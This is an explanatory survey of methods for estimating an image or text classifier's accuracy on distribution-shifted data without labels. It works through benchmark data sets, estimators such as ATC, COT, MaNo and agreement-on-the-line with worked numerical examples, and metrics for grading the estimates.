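# Comparing methods that estimate a classifier's accuracy on shifted data without labels

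## The problem and the data sets used to study it

A classifier is a program that assigns each input, such as a photograph or a product review, to one of a fixed set of classes. Its accuracy is the share of inputs it assigns correctly. Developers usually measure accuracy on labelled examples held back from training, but the result applies to later inputs only if they come from the same distribution, and often they do not. For example, a hospital may stain its tissue slides differently, or a wildlife camera may face denser vegetation. Researchers call such a change a distribution shift, and it can reduce accuracy, sometimes by twenty percentage points or more. Measuring accuracy on the new data requires new labels, which take money and expert time to produce, so researchers try to estimate it without them. Several groups have compared the proposed methods. A method that performs best in one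 comparison can do poorly in another, so interpreting the results requires knowing what each group tested.

### The task

An accuracy estimator uses labelled source data to predict a trained classifier's accuracy on unlabelled target data. The source data come from the distribution the classifier was trained on, and the estimator uses a validation portion held out from training. The target data come from a different distribution. The classifier stays fixed. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) stress in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* that the aim is to learn how well the classifier does, and that adapting it to the new data is a separate problem. Yu, Li and colleagues (2025) define the task a little more loosely in *ODP-Bench* and also admit surrogate scores, which should rise with accuracy but are not estimates of it. Researchers who compare methods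 have the true target labels but use them only to grade the estimates.

The set-up is realistic for many applications. Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2021) point out in *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation* that hundreds of thousands of motion-triggered wildlife cameras are active worldwide, but only a small subset have labelled images. Hospitals likewise accumulate tissue slides in normal operation, but labelling them takes painstaking work by pathologists. The set-up is less realistic for other applications, such as Amazon reviews, which always come with star ratings, so there is no practical need to estimate a rating classifier's accuracy without them.

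Many estimators start from the classifier's confidence, the largest class probability it assigns to an input. A neural network computes a number for each class, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one. A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is correct, so that it gets 80% of the inputs right among those on which it has 80% confidence. If a classifier were calibrated on the target data, its average confidence there would equal its accuracy, and the accuracy could be estimated without labels.

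Networks are often miscalibrated even on source data. A common correction is temperature scaling, which divides all logits by one number fitted on source validation data. For logits of 4, 2 and 0, softmax gives the top class a probability of 87%; dividing the logits by 2 lowers it to 67%. The order of the classes stays the same, so scaling changes the confidence but not the predictions. This corrects calibration on source data, but Garg and colleagues, drawing on earlier experiments, note that networks calibrated this way seldom stay calibrated on new distributions. Yu and colleagues found the same problem when they plotted accuracy against confidence. The calibration error was much larger on artistic renditions of ImageNet objects and on microscope images from new laboratory batches than on ordinary ImageNet photographs.

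### Why the comparison has to be empirical

Garg and colleagues prove that no estimator can succeed on every kind of shift. Even with complete knowledge of the joint source distribution of inputs and labels and of the target input distribution, the target accuracy of an arbitrary classifier cannot be determined unless assumptions about the shift leave only one possible p_t(y|x), the probability of each label y given an input x on the target. In the two-class case, if two different labelling rules both fit what is known, we can construct a classifier that, wherever the rules disagree, predicts the label that is less likely under the first rule than under the second. Its error is higher under the first rule, so its accuracy can't be determined without knowing which rule holds, and the available data fit both.

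Either of two standard assumptions about the shift is enough to determine a classifier's target error. Under covariate shift, the inputs change but p(y|x) does not, so each source error can be reweighted by p_t(x)/p_s(x), where p_t and p_s are the target and source probabilities. Under label shift, the class proportions change but the inputs within each class keep the same distribution, so the right weight is p_t(y)/p_s(y). Garg and colleagues give an example that fits both assumptions, in which the source mixes two bell curves, one per class, and the target mixes the same curves in different proportions. Suppose the curves are centred at −1 and +1 with unit variance and equal shares in the source, the lower curve supplies 90% of target inputs, and the classifier predicts the upper class only above 1. Its target error is then about 7% under label shift and about 22% under covariate shift,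 although the inputs are identical. (The paper states that the two errors differ for every classifier, which is too strong and results from a sign error in the derivation. A cut-off at 0 gives 16% under both assumptions. But one classifier with two possible errors is enough to show that the inputs alone don't determine the error.) Every estimator therefore relies on some assumption about the shift, and only trials can show how often it works on the shifts people meet in practice.

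### What changes between source and target

Most of the trials use image classifiers, and the source data set is often CIFAR-10 or ImageNet. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training and 10,000 test images, each 32 pixels square, in ten classes such as cat, ship and truck. ImageNet has about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes and 50,000 validation images. Researchers have built many target sets to go with them.

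The easiest way to make a target set is to corrupt the test images with software. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, built ImageNet-C this way. They used 15 corruption types, among them sensor noise, motion blur, snow and JPEG compression, each at five severities. They added four more types, one for each family of corruptions (noise, blur, weather and digital), so the full set has 95 corrupted versions of the same images. CIFAR-10-C is a smaller counterpart built from CIFAR-10. The corruptions represent average bad conditions and are not tuned to fool a particular network. Each image keeps its original label, so researchers get dozens of target sets, graded from mild to severe, without any annotation work. This convenience explains much of their popularity in this field. Results on them call for caution, however,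 because Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *WILDS*, cite evidence that robustness to synthetic shifts need not carry over to shifts in deployment.

A natural shift arises from how people collected the data, and it can be almost invisible. In *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2018) repeated the original collection of CIFAR-10 as closely as they could. They drew on the same archive of 80 million small images, matched the proportions of search keywords that had supplied each class, and imitated the original annotation process. The new set of about 2,000 images, CIFAR-10.1, looks like the old one, yet standard networks fell from about 93% accuracy to 85%, and the best model from 97% to 93%. The order of the models hardly changed, and a straight line with a slope of about 1.6 related new accuracy to old. On a target set like this one, accuracy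 on the source data already ranks models well, so another score is useful for ranking only if it does better. ImageNet-V2 is a similar replication of ImageNet, with three versions of 10,000 images, each selected by a different strategy.

Other collections change the style of the image but keep the object. ImageNet-R contains 30,000 renditions of 200 ImageNet classes as paintings, cartoons, toys and video-game graphics. ImageNet-Sketch has drawings of all 1,000 classes. PACS covers only seven categories but in four styles (photo, art painting, cartoon and sketch), and researchers usually train a network on three styles and test it on the fourth.

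BREEDS is used to study subpopulation shift, in which the target data contain different subgroups of a class than the training data. It merges ImageNet's original classes into broader ones using ImageNet's class hierarchy, then puts some of the original classes in the training data and others in the target data. If the broad class were "dog", the network would learn it from certain breeds and be tested on others. BREEDS comprises four data sets, and for each one Garg and colleagues assembled 99 target sets with familiar subgroups and 99 with unseen ones. They used the same corruptions and natural shifts in both, which separates the effect of new subgroups from the effect of poor images. They trained these networks from scratch because a network pretrained on ImageNet would already have seen the supposedly new subgroups.

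Field data come from applications where specialists had encountered the shift. The main collection is WILDS, ten data sets that Koh and colleagues adapted with the help of such specialists. The comparisons of accuracy estimators use six of them. In Camelyon17, for example, a network is trained to detect tumour tissue in small patches of lymph-node slides from some hospitals and then applied to patches from a different hospital, where staining and patients differ. The table gives the performance that Koh and colleagues measured with standard training, with and without the shift.

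| Data set | What the classifier predicts | What differs in the target data | Without shift | With shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | Animal species in a camera-trap photo, 182 classes | Other cameras | 47.0 | 31.0 |
| Camelyon17 | Tumour or normal tissue | Another hospital | 93.2 | 70.3 |
| RxRx1 | Genetic treatment of cells under a microscope, 1,139 classes | Other experimental batches | 39.8 | 29.9 |
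| FMoW | Building or land use in a satellite image, 62 classes | Later years; worst region | 48.6 | 32.3 |
| Amazon | Star rating of a review | Other reviewers; reviewer at the 10th percentile | 71.9 | 53.8 |
| CivilComments | Whether an online comment is toxic | Worst group among comments that mention one of eight demographic identities | 92.2 | 56.0 |

*Figures are accuracy in percent, except for iWildCam, where they are macro F1, a score that gives rare species the same weight as common ones.*

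Part of such a drop can occur because the target data are harder. Koh and colleagues give the example of densely sown wheat fields, where a network has more trouble picking out single wheat heads and would even if it had trained on those fields. Improving training requires separating this difficulty from the effect of training on different data, but a good accuracy estimator only has to account for both. More importantly for this comparison, WILDS includes only data sets on which the shift substantially reduced performance. It leaves out others on which it did not, such as object recognition for self-driving cars across locations. The collection therefore gives little information about how often an estimator predicts a drop that doesn't occur.

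The last group of target sets consists of known subgroups on which classifiers do worst. In Waterbirds, a partly synthetic data set, the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and most waterbirds in the training images have water behind them. A network can do well by relying on the background, but it then fails on waterbirds over land, the subgroup that Yu and colleagues use as the target set. From CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits in which the task is to recognise blond hair, they take blond men, and from CheXpert, a set of chest X-rays, they take ill women. Unlike the new subgroups in BREEDS, these may well appear in the training data, but too rarely or against the dominant pattern. Two properties of these targets affect any result obtained with them. Each contains a single class (every bird in the Waterbirds target is a waterbird), so the class proportions shift as far as they can.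 The targets are also small, with 642, 180 and 661 images respectively, so one changed prediction on the 180 blond men moves the accuracy by more than half a percentage point.

### Three designs for a comparison

Researchers using these data sets must also decide what to hold fixed. Garg and colleagues keep one model fixed, estimate its accuracy on different target sets, and report the average gap between estimated and true accuracy in percentage points. This design suits a developer who wants to know whether a deployed model is still, say, 90% accurate.

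Other studies also follow one model across many target sets but grade the scores by correlation, or whether they rise and fall with the true accuracy. Surrogate scores can then be included in the comparison, and a constant bias does not affect the result. An estimator that is 15 points too high on every target set would have a perfect correlation despite its large error.

Yu and colleagues instead fix a target set, apply each method to many models, and compute the rank correlation between the resulting scores and the models' true accuracies. This shows how well a method can help a user choose among already trained models. Their benchmark has 1,444 trained models and 29 target sets, with 109 models used for the ImageNet variants. An estimator whose estimates are 15 points too high would still rank the models correctly if the error were the same for every model. If it overestimated the accuracy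 of overconfident models more than that of less confident ones, the ranking could be wrong, even if the estimates tracked each model's accuracy well across target sets.

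## The estimators and how each is computed

The estimators use different information from the classifier, and their other requirements range from nothing to a new network trained for each target set. An invented example illustrates the simpler estimators. Suppose a classifier labels eight of ten source validation inputs correctly, so its source accuracy is 80%. Its confidences on those inputs are 0.99, 0.97, 0.95, 0.92, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.70, 0.60 and 0.55. On ten unlabelled target inputs, its confidences are 0.98, 0.95, 0.90, 0.80, 0.72, 0.66, 0.62, 0.58, 0.50 and 0.45.

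### Confidence

Average confidence (AC) is simply the mean confidence on the target data, read as an accuracy. If c(x) is the confidence on input x and there are n target inputs, then

AC = (1/n) Σ c(x).

The ten target confidences add up to 7.16, so AC is 71.6%. Computing it takes one pass of the target data through the classifier. AC can be correct without full calibration if overconfidence on some inputs cancels underconfidence on others. But networks tend to be overconfident overall on shifted data, which makes AC too high.

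Guillory, Shankar and colleagues, in *Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions*, proposed the difference of confidences (DoC) as a remedy. It starts from the known source accuracy and subtracts the fall in mean confidence:

estimated accuracy = source accuracy − (mean source confidence − mean target confidence).

The source confidences average 82.3%, so mean confidence falls by 10.7 points and DoC gives 80 − 10.7 = 69.3%. This equals AC minus the classifier's overconfidence on the source data, which was 2.3 points. DoC is therefore correct if the shift leaves the overconfidence unchanged, and too high if the overconfidence grows. If temperature scaling makes mean source confidence exactly equal to source accuracy, DoC and AC are the same.

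Garg and colleagues' equation for DoC mixes errors with accuracies. It adds the change in confidence to the source error, so in the example the estimated error would be 20 − 10.7 = 9.3%, and the fall in confidence would raise the estimated accuracy to 90.7%. *Characterizing Out-of-Distribution Error via Optimal Transport* (Lu, Qin and colleagues, 2023) gives a consistent version in terms of error. It replaces each confidence with one minus the confidence, so the estimated error is 20 + 28.4 − 17.7 = 30.7%, and the estimated accuracy is again 69.3%.

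When the target set contains only some of the source classes, as ImageNet-R does, Guillory and colleagues drop the source inputs from the other classes and take the largest probability among the shared classes only. They also fit a regression on shifted data sets with known labels to predict the fall in accuracy from the fall in confidence. They call this regression DoC and the plain subtraction DoC-Feat. Later comparisons usually test the subtraction but call it DoC.

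Average thresholded confidence (ATC), which Garg and colleagues introduced, counts inputs instead of averaging their confidences. The user picks a threshold t so that the share of source validation inputs scoring below t equals the source error rate. The share of target inputs scoring below t is the estimated target error. In the example, the source error is 20%, so t must be above the two lowest source confidences, 0.55 and 0.60, and no higher than the next, 0.70. With t = 0.65, six of the ten target inputs score above the threshold, so ATC estimates 60% accuracy. Thresholds of 0.61 and 0.69 fit the source data equally well but give estimates of 70% and 50%. This ambiguity comes from having only ten validation inputs and becomes negligible with thousands.

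ATC can estimate accuracy correctly even when some inputs below the threshold are classified correctly, as long as an equal number above it are misclassified, because the two groups cancel in the count. ATC sets the threshold so that these numbers are equal on the source validation data, and the target estimate is right if they are also equal on the shifted data.

Garg and colleagues prove that ATC can stay accurate under shift in a simple artificial case. Each input has two features, one that always determines the class and a spurious one that only tends to go with it, as water in the background tends to go with waterbirds. A linear classifier that relies on both makes mistakes only where the spurious feature points to the wrong class. If the target data contain more of these misleading inputs, but the inputs look the same as before, the classifier gets the same fraction of them wrong and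 the same fraction scores below the threshold. ATC therefore stays accurate however common they become. The proof no longer holds if the reliable feature changes too. When its range shrinks, so that the inputs farthest from the decision boundary disappear, the target can lose unconfident correct predictions without losing confident mistakes, and ATC overestimates the accuracy.

Garg and colleagues give two versions of ATC. ATC-MC scores each input by its maximum confidence, and ATC-NE scores it by negative entropy, Σ p log p over the class probabilities, which is highest when one class has all the probability. With more than two classes, the two scores can rank inputs differently. Probabilities of 0.6, 0.4 and 0 have the same maximum as 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, but their negative entropies are −0.67 and −0.95, so ATC-NE ranks the first prediction as more certain. With two classes, both scores rank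 inputs in the same order, and temperature scaling doesn't change that order, so ATC gives the same estimate with either score, scaled or not.

Importance re-weighting (IM) adapts covariate-shift weights to a classifier's confidence. The user sorts the source validation inputs into bins by confidence, measures the error in each bin, and averages these errors, weighting each by the share of target inputs that fall in its bin. IM assumes that predictions made with a given confidence are correct as often on the target data as on the source data. It is a simplified form of Mandoline, a method by Mayee Chen and colleagues that lets users specify which properties of the data they expect to shift.

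Unlike AC, DoC and ATC, IM depends on which validation inputs the classifier got wrong. With three bins starting at 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, and two mistakes at confidences of 0.60 and 0.55, the classifier is right on none of the source inputs in the lowest bin, half of those in the middle bin and all of those in the top bin. The target data have three, three and four inputs in these bins, so IM gives (0 + 1.5 + 4)/10 = 55%. If the mistakes had instead been at 0.85 and 0.60, the estimate would be 79%, because the only source input in the lowest bin would be correct and all three target inputs there would therefore count as correct. Using more bins can capture finer differences in accuracy but leaves fewer source inputs in each. Garg and colleagues tried 5, 10 and 50 bins, with either equal widths or equal numbers of inputs, and chose ten bins of equal width.

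Confidence optimal transport (COT), by Lu and colleagues, uses the class proportions in the source data and assumes they are the same in the target data. Suppose half the source labels are cats, 30% are dogs and 20% are foxes. For ten target inputs, we take five cat labels, three dog labels and two fox labels, and pair each input with one label. The mismatch of a pair is one minus the probability that the classifier assigns to that label for that input. An algorithm finds the pairing with the lowest total mismatch, and the average mismatch in that pairing is the estimated error.

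If the classifier's predictions had the right proportions, each input would keep its predicted class at a cost of one minus the confidence, and COT would equal AC. But suppose the classifier predicts seven cats, one dog and two foxes, so two of the predicted cats must take dog labels. If the costs rise least for the inputs with confidences of 0.50 and 0.45, and the classifier gives "dog" a probability of 0.30 on both, their costs rise by 0.20 and 0.15. This lowers the estimated accuracy from AC's 71.6% to 68.1%. COT can never give a higher accuracy than AC, because changing the predicted classes never lowers the cost.

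The advantage is clearest with an extremely overconfident classifier. If its confidence were 100% on all ten inputs, AC would be 100%. But only five of the inputs are cats, so at least two of the seven cat predictions must be wrong, and COT would give 80%. More generally, Lu and colleagues prove that the error COT predicts is at least half the mismatch between predicted and true class proportions, however poor the calibration. This guarantee depends on the assumption about class proportions. If seven of the ten target inputs really were cats, COT would count a real change in the data as classifier error and underestimate accuracy. A target set with a single class, such as the waterbirds over land, violates the assumption completely.

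A few matches with very high costs can dominate an average, so Lu and colleagues also offer a version with a threshold, COTT. They run the matching on source validation data and set the threshold so that the share of matches costing at least that much equals the source error. The estimated target error is the share of target matches that reach the threshold. Suppose all the source inputs in the example keep their predicted classes. A threshold of 0.35 then separates the two highest source costs, 0.40 and 0.45, from the rest. Four target costs exceed 0.35 (0.38, 0.42 and the 0.70 of each moved input), so COTT estimates 60% accuracy. ATC gives the same estimate here because the moved inputs already had low confidence. COTT's estimate would be lower than ATC's if the matching had moved confident predictions.

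Matching takes more computation than the other confidence-based methods because its running time grows with the cube of the number of inputs. Lu and colleagues therefore draw batches of at most 10,000 target inputs and average the estimates. One batch takes about ten seconds.

### The shape of predictions and features

Several methods summarise all class probabilities, or the network's internal features, in a single surrogate score. A developer can convert this score into an accuracy estimate by fitting a regression. *Energy-Based Automated Model Evaluation* (Peng, Zou and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual procedure. The developer makes synthetic test sets with known labels, computes the score and the true accuracy on each, fits a straight line, and uses it to estimate accuracy from the target set's score. For instance, if a score of 0.50 went with 90% accuracy and a score of 0.40 with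 70%, a target score of 0.45 would give an estimate of 80%. This assumes that the line still holds for the target shift. Garg and colleagues object that the relation between score and accuracy can vary a lot with the kind of shift, and that choosing suitable labelled sets requires knowledge of the shift that developers may lack before deployment.

The nuclear norm, which Weijian Deng and colleagues proposed as a score in 2023, measures both how confident the predictions are and how evenly they cover the classes. The user puts the class probabilities into a matrix with one row for each of the N inputs and one column for each of the K classes, then sums the matrix's singular values, which measure how strongly the matrix acts along independent directions. For 100 inputs and four classes, fully confident predictions divided equally among the classes give a norm of 20, the maximum. If the classifier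 is equally confident but puts every input in the same class, the norm is 10, and if it gives each class a probability of 25% on every input, the norm is 5. Mean confidence is 100% in the first two cases, so AC would give the same estimate for both.

This sensitivity is useful when a shift causes a network to predict a few classes far too often, but it is a drawback when the target data contain only a few classes, since even perfect predictions would then get a low score. The score needs no source data. It is computed with a singular value decomposition, whose computing time grows roughly with the square of the number of classes when there are more inputs than classes.

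Xie, Odonnat and colleagues (2024), in *MANO*, propose a score that avoids this decomposition. MaNo raises every entry of the probability matrix to the fourth power, averages the results over all NK entries, and takes the fourth root:

MaNo = ((1/NK) Σ q⁴)^(1/4),

where q runs over the entries. The fourth power gives most of the weight to large probabilities. With ten classes, the score is 0.56 if every prediction is fully confident and 0.10 if every prediction is uniform, so it clearly isn't an accuracy. Each row enters the average separately, which means that MaNo, unlike the nuclear norm, does not fall when all the confident predictions are for one class.

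Xie and colleagues sometimes compute the entries q without softmax, because softmax exponentiates the logits and so magnifies any errors in them. They replace the exponential of a logit z with 1 + z + z²/2, the first terms of its series, and then divide by the sum over classes as usual. For logits of 4, 2 and 0, this lowers the top class's probability from 87% to 68%. In practice they also subtract the smallest polynomial value before dividing, which raises it to 75%. The polynomial rises again for logits below −1, so a logit of −6 gets the same weight as a logit of 4. This is less strange than it looks, because they treat the absolute size of a logit as a measure of the input's distance from a decision boundary, and they assume that a good boundary runs through regions with few inputs.

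To choose between the two formulas, they average −log p over all inputs and classes. They use the polynomial if this average is at most 5 and softmax otherwise. The average is low when the network is uncertain. As the formula is printed, the average cannot fall below log K, where K is the number of classes, so with more than 148 classes it always exceeds 5 and they would always use softmax. This is hard to reconcile with their report that the average stayed at or below 5 under natural shifts, because one of their natural-shift data sets, the RxRx1 microscope images, has 1,139 classes. Their code may subtract a constant that the formula omits.

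The dispersion score, from earlier work by Xie and colleagues, uses the features from the network's last layer before the logits. It groups the target inputs by predicted class, averages the features in each group, and measures how far these averages are from the average over all inputs, giving larger groups more weight. The idea is that the groups are far apart on data the network classifies well and move closer together when a shift makes the classes harder to distinguish. Computing the score takes one pass through the network and requires no source data or labels. However, it measures only how far apart the groups are, not whether each input is in the right group.

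Meta-distribution energy (MDE), the score that Peng and colleagues propose, starts from a quantity called the energy of an input,

Z(x) = −T log Σ exp(z_k/T),

where z_k is the logit for class k and T is a temperature. Large logits give a low energy. Peng and colleagues found on CIFAR-10 images with synthetic fog that mean energy rose and accuracy fell as the fog grew thicker. MDE goes a step further and applies a softmax across the inputs of the test set, so that every input gets a share of the total. The score is the mean of the negative logarithms of these shares.

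MDE simplifies to log Σ exp(Z(x)) minus the mean of Z(x), where the sum runs over the test inputs. Adding the same amount to every energy leaves it unchanged. For example, three inputs with energies of −10, −8 and −6 give an MDE of 2.14, and so do energies of −8, −6 and −4. If the three energies are equal, MDE is 1.10, whatever their level. MDE therefore measures how unevenly energy is spread over the inputs, not its overall level, although the observation behind it concerns the mean. The score also depends on the number of inputs, N, because its minimum is log N. That minimum is about 7.6 for 2,000 inputs and 9.2 for 10,000, so scores are comparable only if the test sets are the same size or the difference is corrected for. Computing MDE takes little compute and needs only the logits.

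### Agreement between models

Checking whether two networks trained on the same task give the same answer requires no labels. The simplest estimator based on this comparison, the generalized disagreement equality (GDE), comes from Yiding Jiang and colleagues. The developer trains a second network on the same data with a different random initialisation or data order, and uses the share of target inputs on which the two networks disagree as the estimated error. If they disagree on three of the ten inputs in the example, the estimated accuracy is 70%.

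Disagreement between two training runs equals their error, on average, if the collection of possible training runs is calibrated. Suppose 80% of runs label a group of images "cat" and 20% label them "dog", and 80% of the images are cats and the rest are dogs. A randomly chosen run wrongly labels an image "cat" with probability 0.8 × 0.2 and wrongly labels it "dog" with probability 0.2 × 0.8, so its error is 32%. Two runs disagree with probability 2 × 0.8 × 0.2, which is also 32%. The rates match because the second run's labels have the same 80/20 split as the true labels. They no longer match when the runs share a mistake. If a shift makes nearly every run label blurred cats as dogs, the runs will agree with each other and GDE will overestimate their accuracy.

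GDE requires two networks, which doubles the training computation. This matters for large data sets. Garg and colleagues could train the pair for only ten epochs (passes through the training data) on full ImageNet, and they added a 200-class version on which they could train for 50. Temperature scaling doesn't affect GDE, because GDE uses only the predicted classes.

Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, use agreement in a way that does not require it to equal accuracy. They build on a finding by John Miller and colleagues that, under many shifts, a straight line relates the source accuracies of different models to their target accuracies. The line fits best on a probit scale, which replaces a share by the point on a standard bell curve that has this share of the curve to its left. On this scale 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 98% about 2. If Φ⁻¹ is the probit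 function, then

Φ⁻¹(target accuracy) = a · Φ⁻¹(source accuracy) + b.

A developer who knew the slope a and the intercept b could compute every model's target accuracy from its source accuracy, but estimating a and b from accuracies requires target labels.

Baek and colleagues found that agreement between pairs of neural networks follows nearly the same line as accuracy. Their method, ALine-S, therefore computes the agreement of many pairs on source and target data, fits a and b to these values without target labels, and applies them to source accuracy. On CIFAR-10.2, another replication of CIFAR-10, the agreement line had a slope of 0.84 and an intercept of −0.23. The example's source accuracy of 80% is 0.84 on the probit scale, so the line gives 0.84 × 0.84 − 0.23 = 0.48, which corresponds to a target accuracy of 68%.

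ALine-S uses a model's agreement with others only to fit the line. A second procedure, ALine-D, uses it directly. For each pair of models it sets up the equation

mean probit target accuracy = Φ⁻¹(target agreement) + a · (mean probit source accuracy − Φ⁻¹(source agreement)).

Suppose two models each have 80% source accuracy and agree on 82% of source inputs. The line predicts they will agree on about 70% of target inputs. If they agree on only 66%, the equation gives an average target accuracy of about 64%, compared with 68% from ALine-S. Each model appears in several such equations, and a least-squares fit finds the accuracies that best satisfy them. The equations have a unique solution only with at least three models.

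Unusually, this method comes with a check on its reliability. In the eight shifts that Baek and colleagues examine most closely, agreement followed a line when accuracy did, and only then. On the satellite images of FMoW, R squared was above 0.99 for both. On the tissue slides of Camelyon17, it was 0.26 for accuracy and 0.23 for agreement, so a developer could have seen from the unlabelled data that the estimates were unreliable. The relationship has been observed but not fully explained, and it appears to be specific to neural networks. For other kinds of model, such as random forests, agreement can also follow a line, but with a different slope and intercept from accuracy.

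Baek and colleagues show that a developer can train one network and use its checkpoints, copies saved during training, instead of training several models. They saved predictions every five epochs for a CIFAR-10 network and after every epoch for an ImageNet network. The agreement between checkpoints gave a good fit, though the estimates were slightly worse than with independently trained models.

Self-training ensemble methods train new models for each target set. Ching-Yao Chuang and colleagues proposed comparing a classifier with other models trained to produce similar features on source and target data, and counting disagreements as errors. Jiefeng Chen and colleagues added self-training. Their method trains an ensemble on the labelled source data and compares its majority vote with the classifier's prediction on every target input. When the two differ, the method treats the classifier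 as wrong, adds the input to the training data with the ensemble's vote as its label, and trains the ensemble again. After several rounds, the estimated accuracy is the share of target inputs on which the ensemble and classifier agree. The procedure can expose mistakes that two ordinary training runs would share, but it takes many training runs and needs the source data throughout. If the ensemble's votes are wrong, further rounds can reinforce them.

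### Proxy tasks and distances

A developer who lacks labels for the real task can measure performance on another task whose answers are known. In rotation prediction, software turns each image by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees, and the network has to recognise the angle. Deng and colleagues suggested in 2021 that rotation accuracy would track classification accuracy when both tasks use the same features. A regression fitted on labelled test sets then estimates classification accuracy from rotation accuracy. The original method trains the network on both tasks together, which changes the classifier itself. Guillory and colleagues keep the classifier's features fixed and train only an additional output for the rotation, so the method can be applied to a finished model. Rotation prediction doesn't work for text, which can't be rotated, or for microscope images, which have no upright position.

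Neighbourhood invariance (NI), by Nathan Ng and colleagues, measures how consistent a classifier's predictions are under small changes to the input. The user makes several altered versions of each target input, for instance by cropping an image or replacing words in a sentence, and runs the classifier on each version. The input's score is the share of versions that receive the most common predicted class. If the classifier labels seven of ten versions of a photograph "cat", two "dog" and one "fox", the score is 0.7. The target set's score is the average over all its inputs. NI needs no training and no source data, but classifying ten versions of each input takes ten times as much computation as classifying it once. An input also gets a score of 1 if the classifier gives the same wrong answer for every version.

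Other methods measure how far the target data have moved from the source data. The Fréchet distance compares the features that a network computes on each. If μ_s and μ_t are the average features and Σ_s and Σ_t their covariance matrices, which describe how the features vary together, the squared distance is

‖μ_s − μ_t‖² + tr(Σ_s + Σ_t − 2(Σ_s Σ_t)^(1/2)).

For one feature, the squared Fréchet distance is the squared difference in means plus the squared difference in standard deviations. If the mean goes from 0 to 1 and the standard deviation from 1 to 2, the squared distance is 2. Weijian Deng and Liang Zheng fitted a regression on synthetic test sets to predict accuracy from this distance. Peng and colleagues criticise the approach for needing the training set at each evaluation, although a developer could compute the training set's mean and covariance once and store them.

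Guillory and colleagues also test two other distances as inputs to their regression. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares the averages of the two sets after transforming the features so that differences anywhere in their distributions show up in the averages. A domain discriminator is a small classifier trained to tell source features from target features, and the better it does, the further apart the two sets are. It must be retrained for each target set and needs source examples. The basic weakness of all these distances is that they measure how much the features have changed, not whether the change affects the predictions. A small shift in the features can push more inputs across a decision boundary than a large one, which may push none.

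Projection norm measures change in the network's parameters. The developer runs the classifier on the target data, then trains a reference network on that data using the classifier's predictions as labels. Baek and colleagues describe the score as the distance between the original network and this reference network. If the classifier's predictions on the target data are consistent with what it learned from the source, training on them should lead to similar parameters. A large distance indicates that the predictions are inconsistent with what it learned. The method requires a new training run for every target set, and the distance doesn't translate naturally into a percentage, so users need a regression to convert it to an accuracy.

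### What each method requires

The table lists what each method needs in its basic form. It lists source data as a test-time requirement only where a stored summary, such as a threshold, would not be enough. Temperature scaling also needs labelled source data, but only once, before the target data arrive.

| Method | Output | Retraining | Several models | Source data at test time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
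| AC | Accuracy | No | No | No |
| DoC | Accuracy | No | No | No; stored accuracy and mean confidence |
| ATC | Accuracy | No | No | No; stored threshold |
| IM | Accuracy | No | No | No; stored error rate for each bin |
| COT | Accuracy | No | No | No; stored class proportions |
| COTT | Accuracy | No | No | No; stored class proportions and threshold |
| Nuclear norm | Surrogate score | No | No | No |
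| MaNo | Surrogate score | No | No | No |
| Dispersion score | Surrogate score | No | No | No |
| MDE | Surrogate score | No | No | No |
| GDE | Accuracy | One additional run | Two | No |
| ALine-S and ALine-D | Accuracy | No, if other models or checkpoints exist | Yes; at least three for ALine-D | No; stored accuracies and agreements |
| Self-training ensembles | Accuracy | Repeatedly for each target set | Yes | Yes |
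| Rotation prediction | Surrogate score | Once, for the rotation task | No | No |
| NI | Surrogate score | No | No | No |
| Fréchet distance | Surrogate score | No | No | No; stored mean and covariance |
| MMD | Surrogate score | No | No | Yes |
| Domain discriminator | Surrogate score | A small classifier for each target set | No | Yes |
| Projection norm | Surrogate score | One run for each target set | A reference network | No |

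## How the quality of an estimate is measured

A hospital deciding whether to use a tumour classifier needs to know how accurate it will be on the hospital's own slides. If the hospital is choosing between several classifiers, it may only need to know which is most accurate. An estimator can be good enough for one of these decisions and useless for the other, so researchers need a different measure for each.

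### Errors in percentage points

The signed error is the estimated accuracy minus the true accuracy. If an estimator gives 84% for a classifier that is right on 76% of the target inputs, its signed error is +8 points. The average gap that Garg and colleagues report is the mean absolute estimation error (MAE), which ignores the sign. For m cases, which may be target sets or models,

MAE = (1/m) Σ |estimated accuracy − true accuracy|.

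MAE suits a decision about deployment because it has the same unit as the accuracy that the user requires. However, errors of the same size can have different consequences. If the hospital requires 80%, the estimate of 84% leads it to use a classifier it should reject. An estimate of 68% is also 8 points off, but it leads to the right decision. The mean signed error shows whether a method tends to overestimate accuracy, which is usually the more dangerous direction. It can't replace MAE, because errors of +10 points on half the target sets and −10 on the other half average to zero. (A method that outputs an upper bound on the error needs another test, namely how often the bound holds and how far it lies above the true error.)

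A low average can also include rare but large errors. If an estimator is off by 1 point on 90 of ImageNet-C's 95 corrupted sets and by 39 points on the other five, its MAE is only 3 points. A plot of the errors against the size of the shift is therefore more useful than a single average to a user who expects a large shift. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) uses such a plot to compare AC with POT, a method that, like COT, uses the class proportions in the training data as its reference. Most of POT's errors stayed below 10 points and did not clearly depend on how much the mix of predicted classes had changed, while AC was more sensitive to that change.

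### Correlation with the true accuracy

Surrogate scores are not percentages, so researchers usually grade them by how closely they follow the true accuracy. For R squared, they plot accuracy against score and fit a straight line:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared distances from the line) / (sum of squared distances from the mean accuracy).

Spearman's rho uses only the order. If n models have no ties, and d is the difference between a model's rank by score and its rank by accuracy, then

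ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1)).

Rho is 1 if the two orders are the same, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and near 0 if they are unrelated. With five models, swapping two adjacent ones lowers rho from 1 to 0.9, and swapping the best and the worst lowers it to −0.6. Yu and colleagues call a method effective on a data set if rho is above 0.7. If scores and accuracies follow a joint normal distribution, a rho of 0.7 means that the method puts about three-quarters of all pairs of models in the right order.

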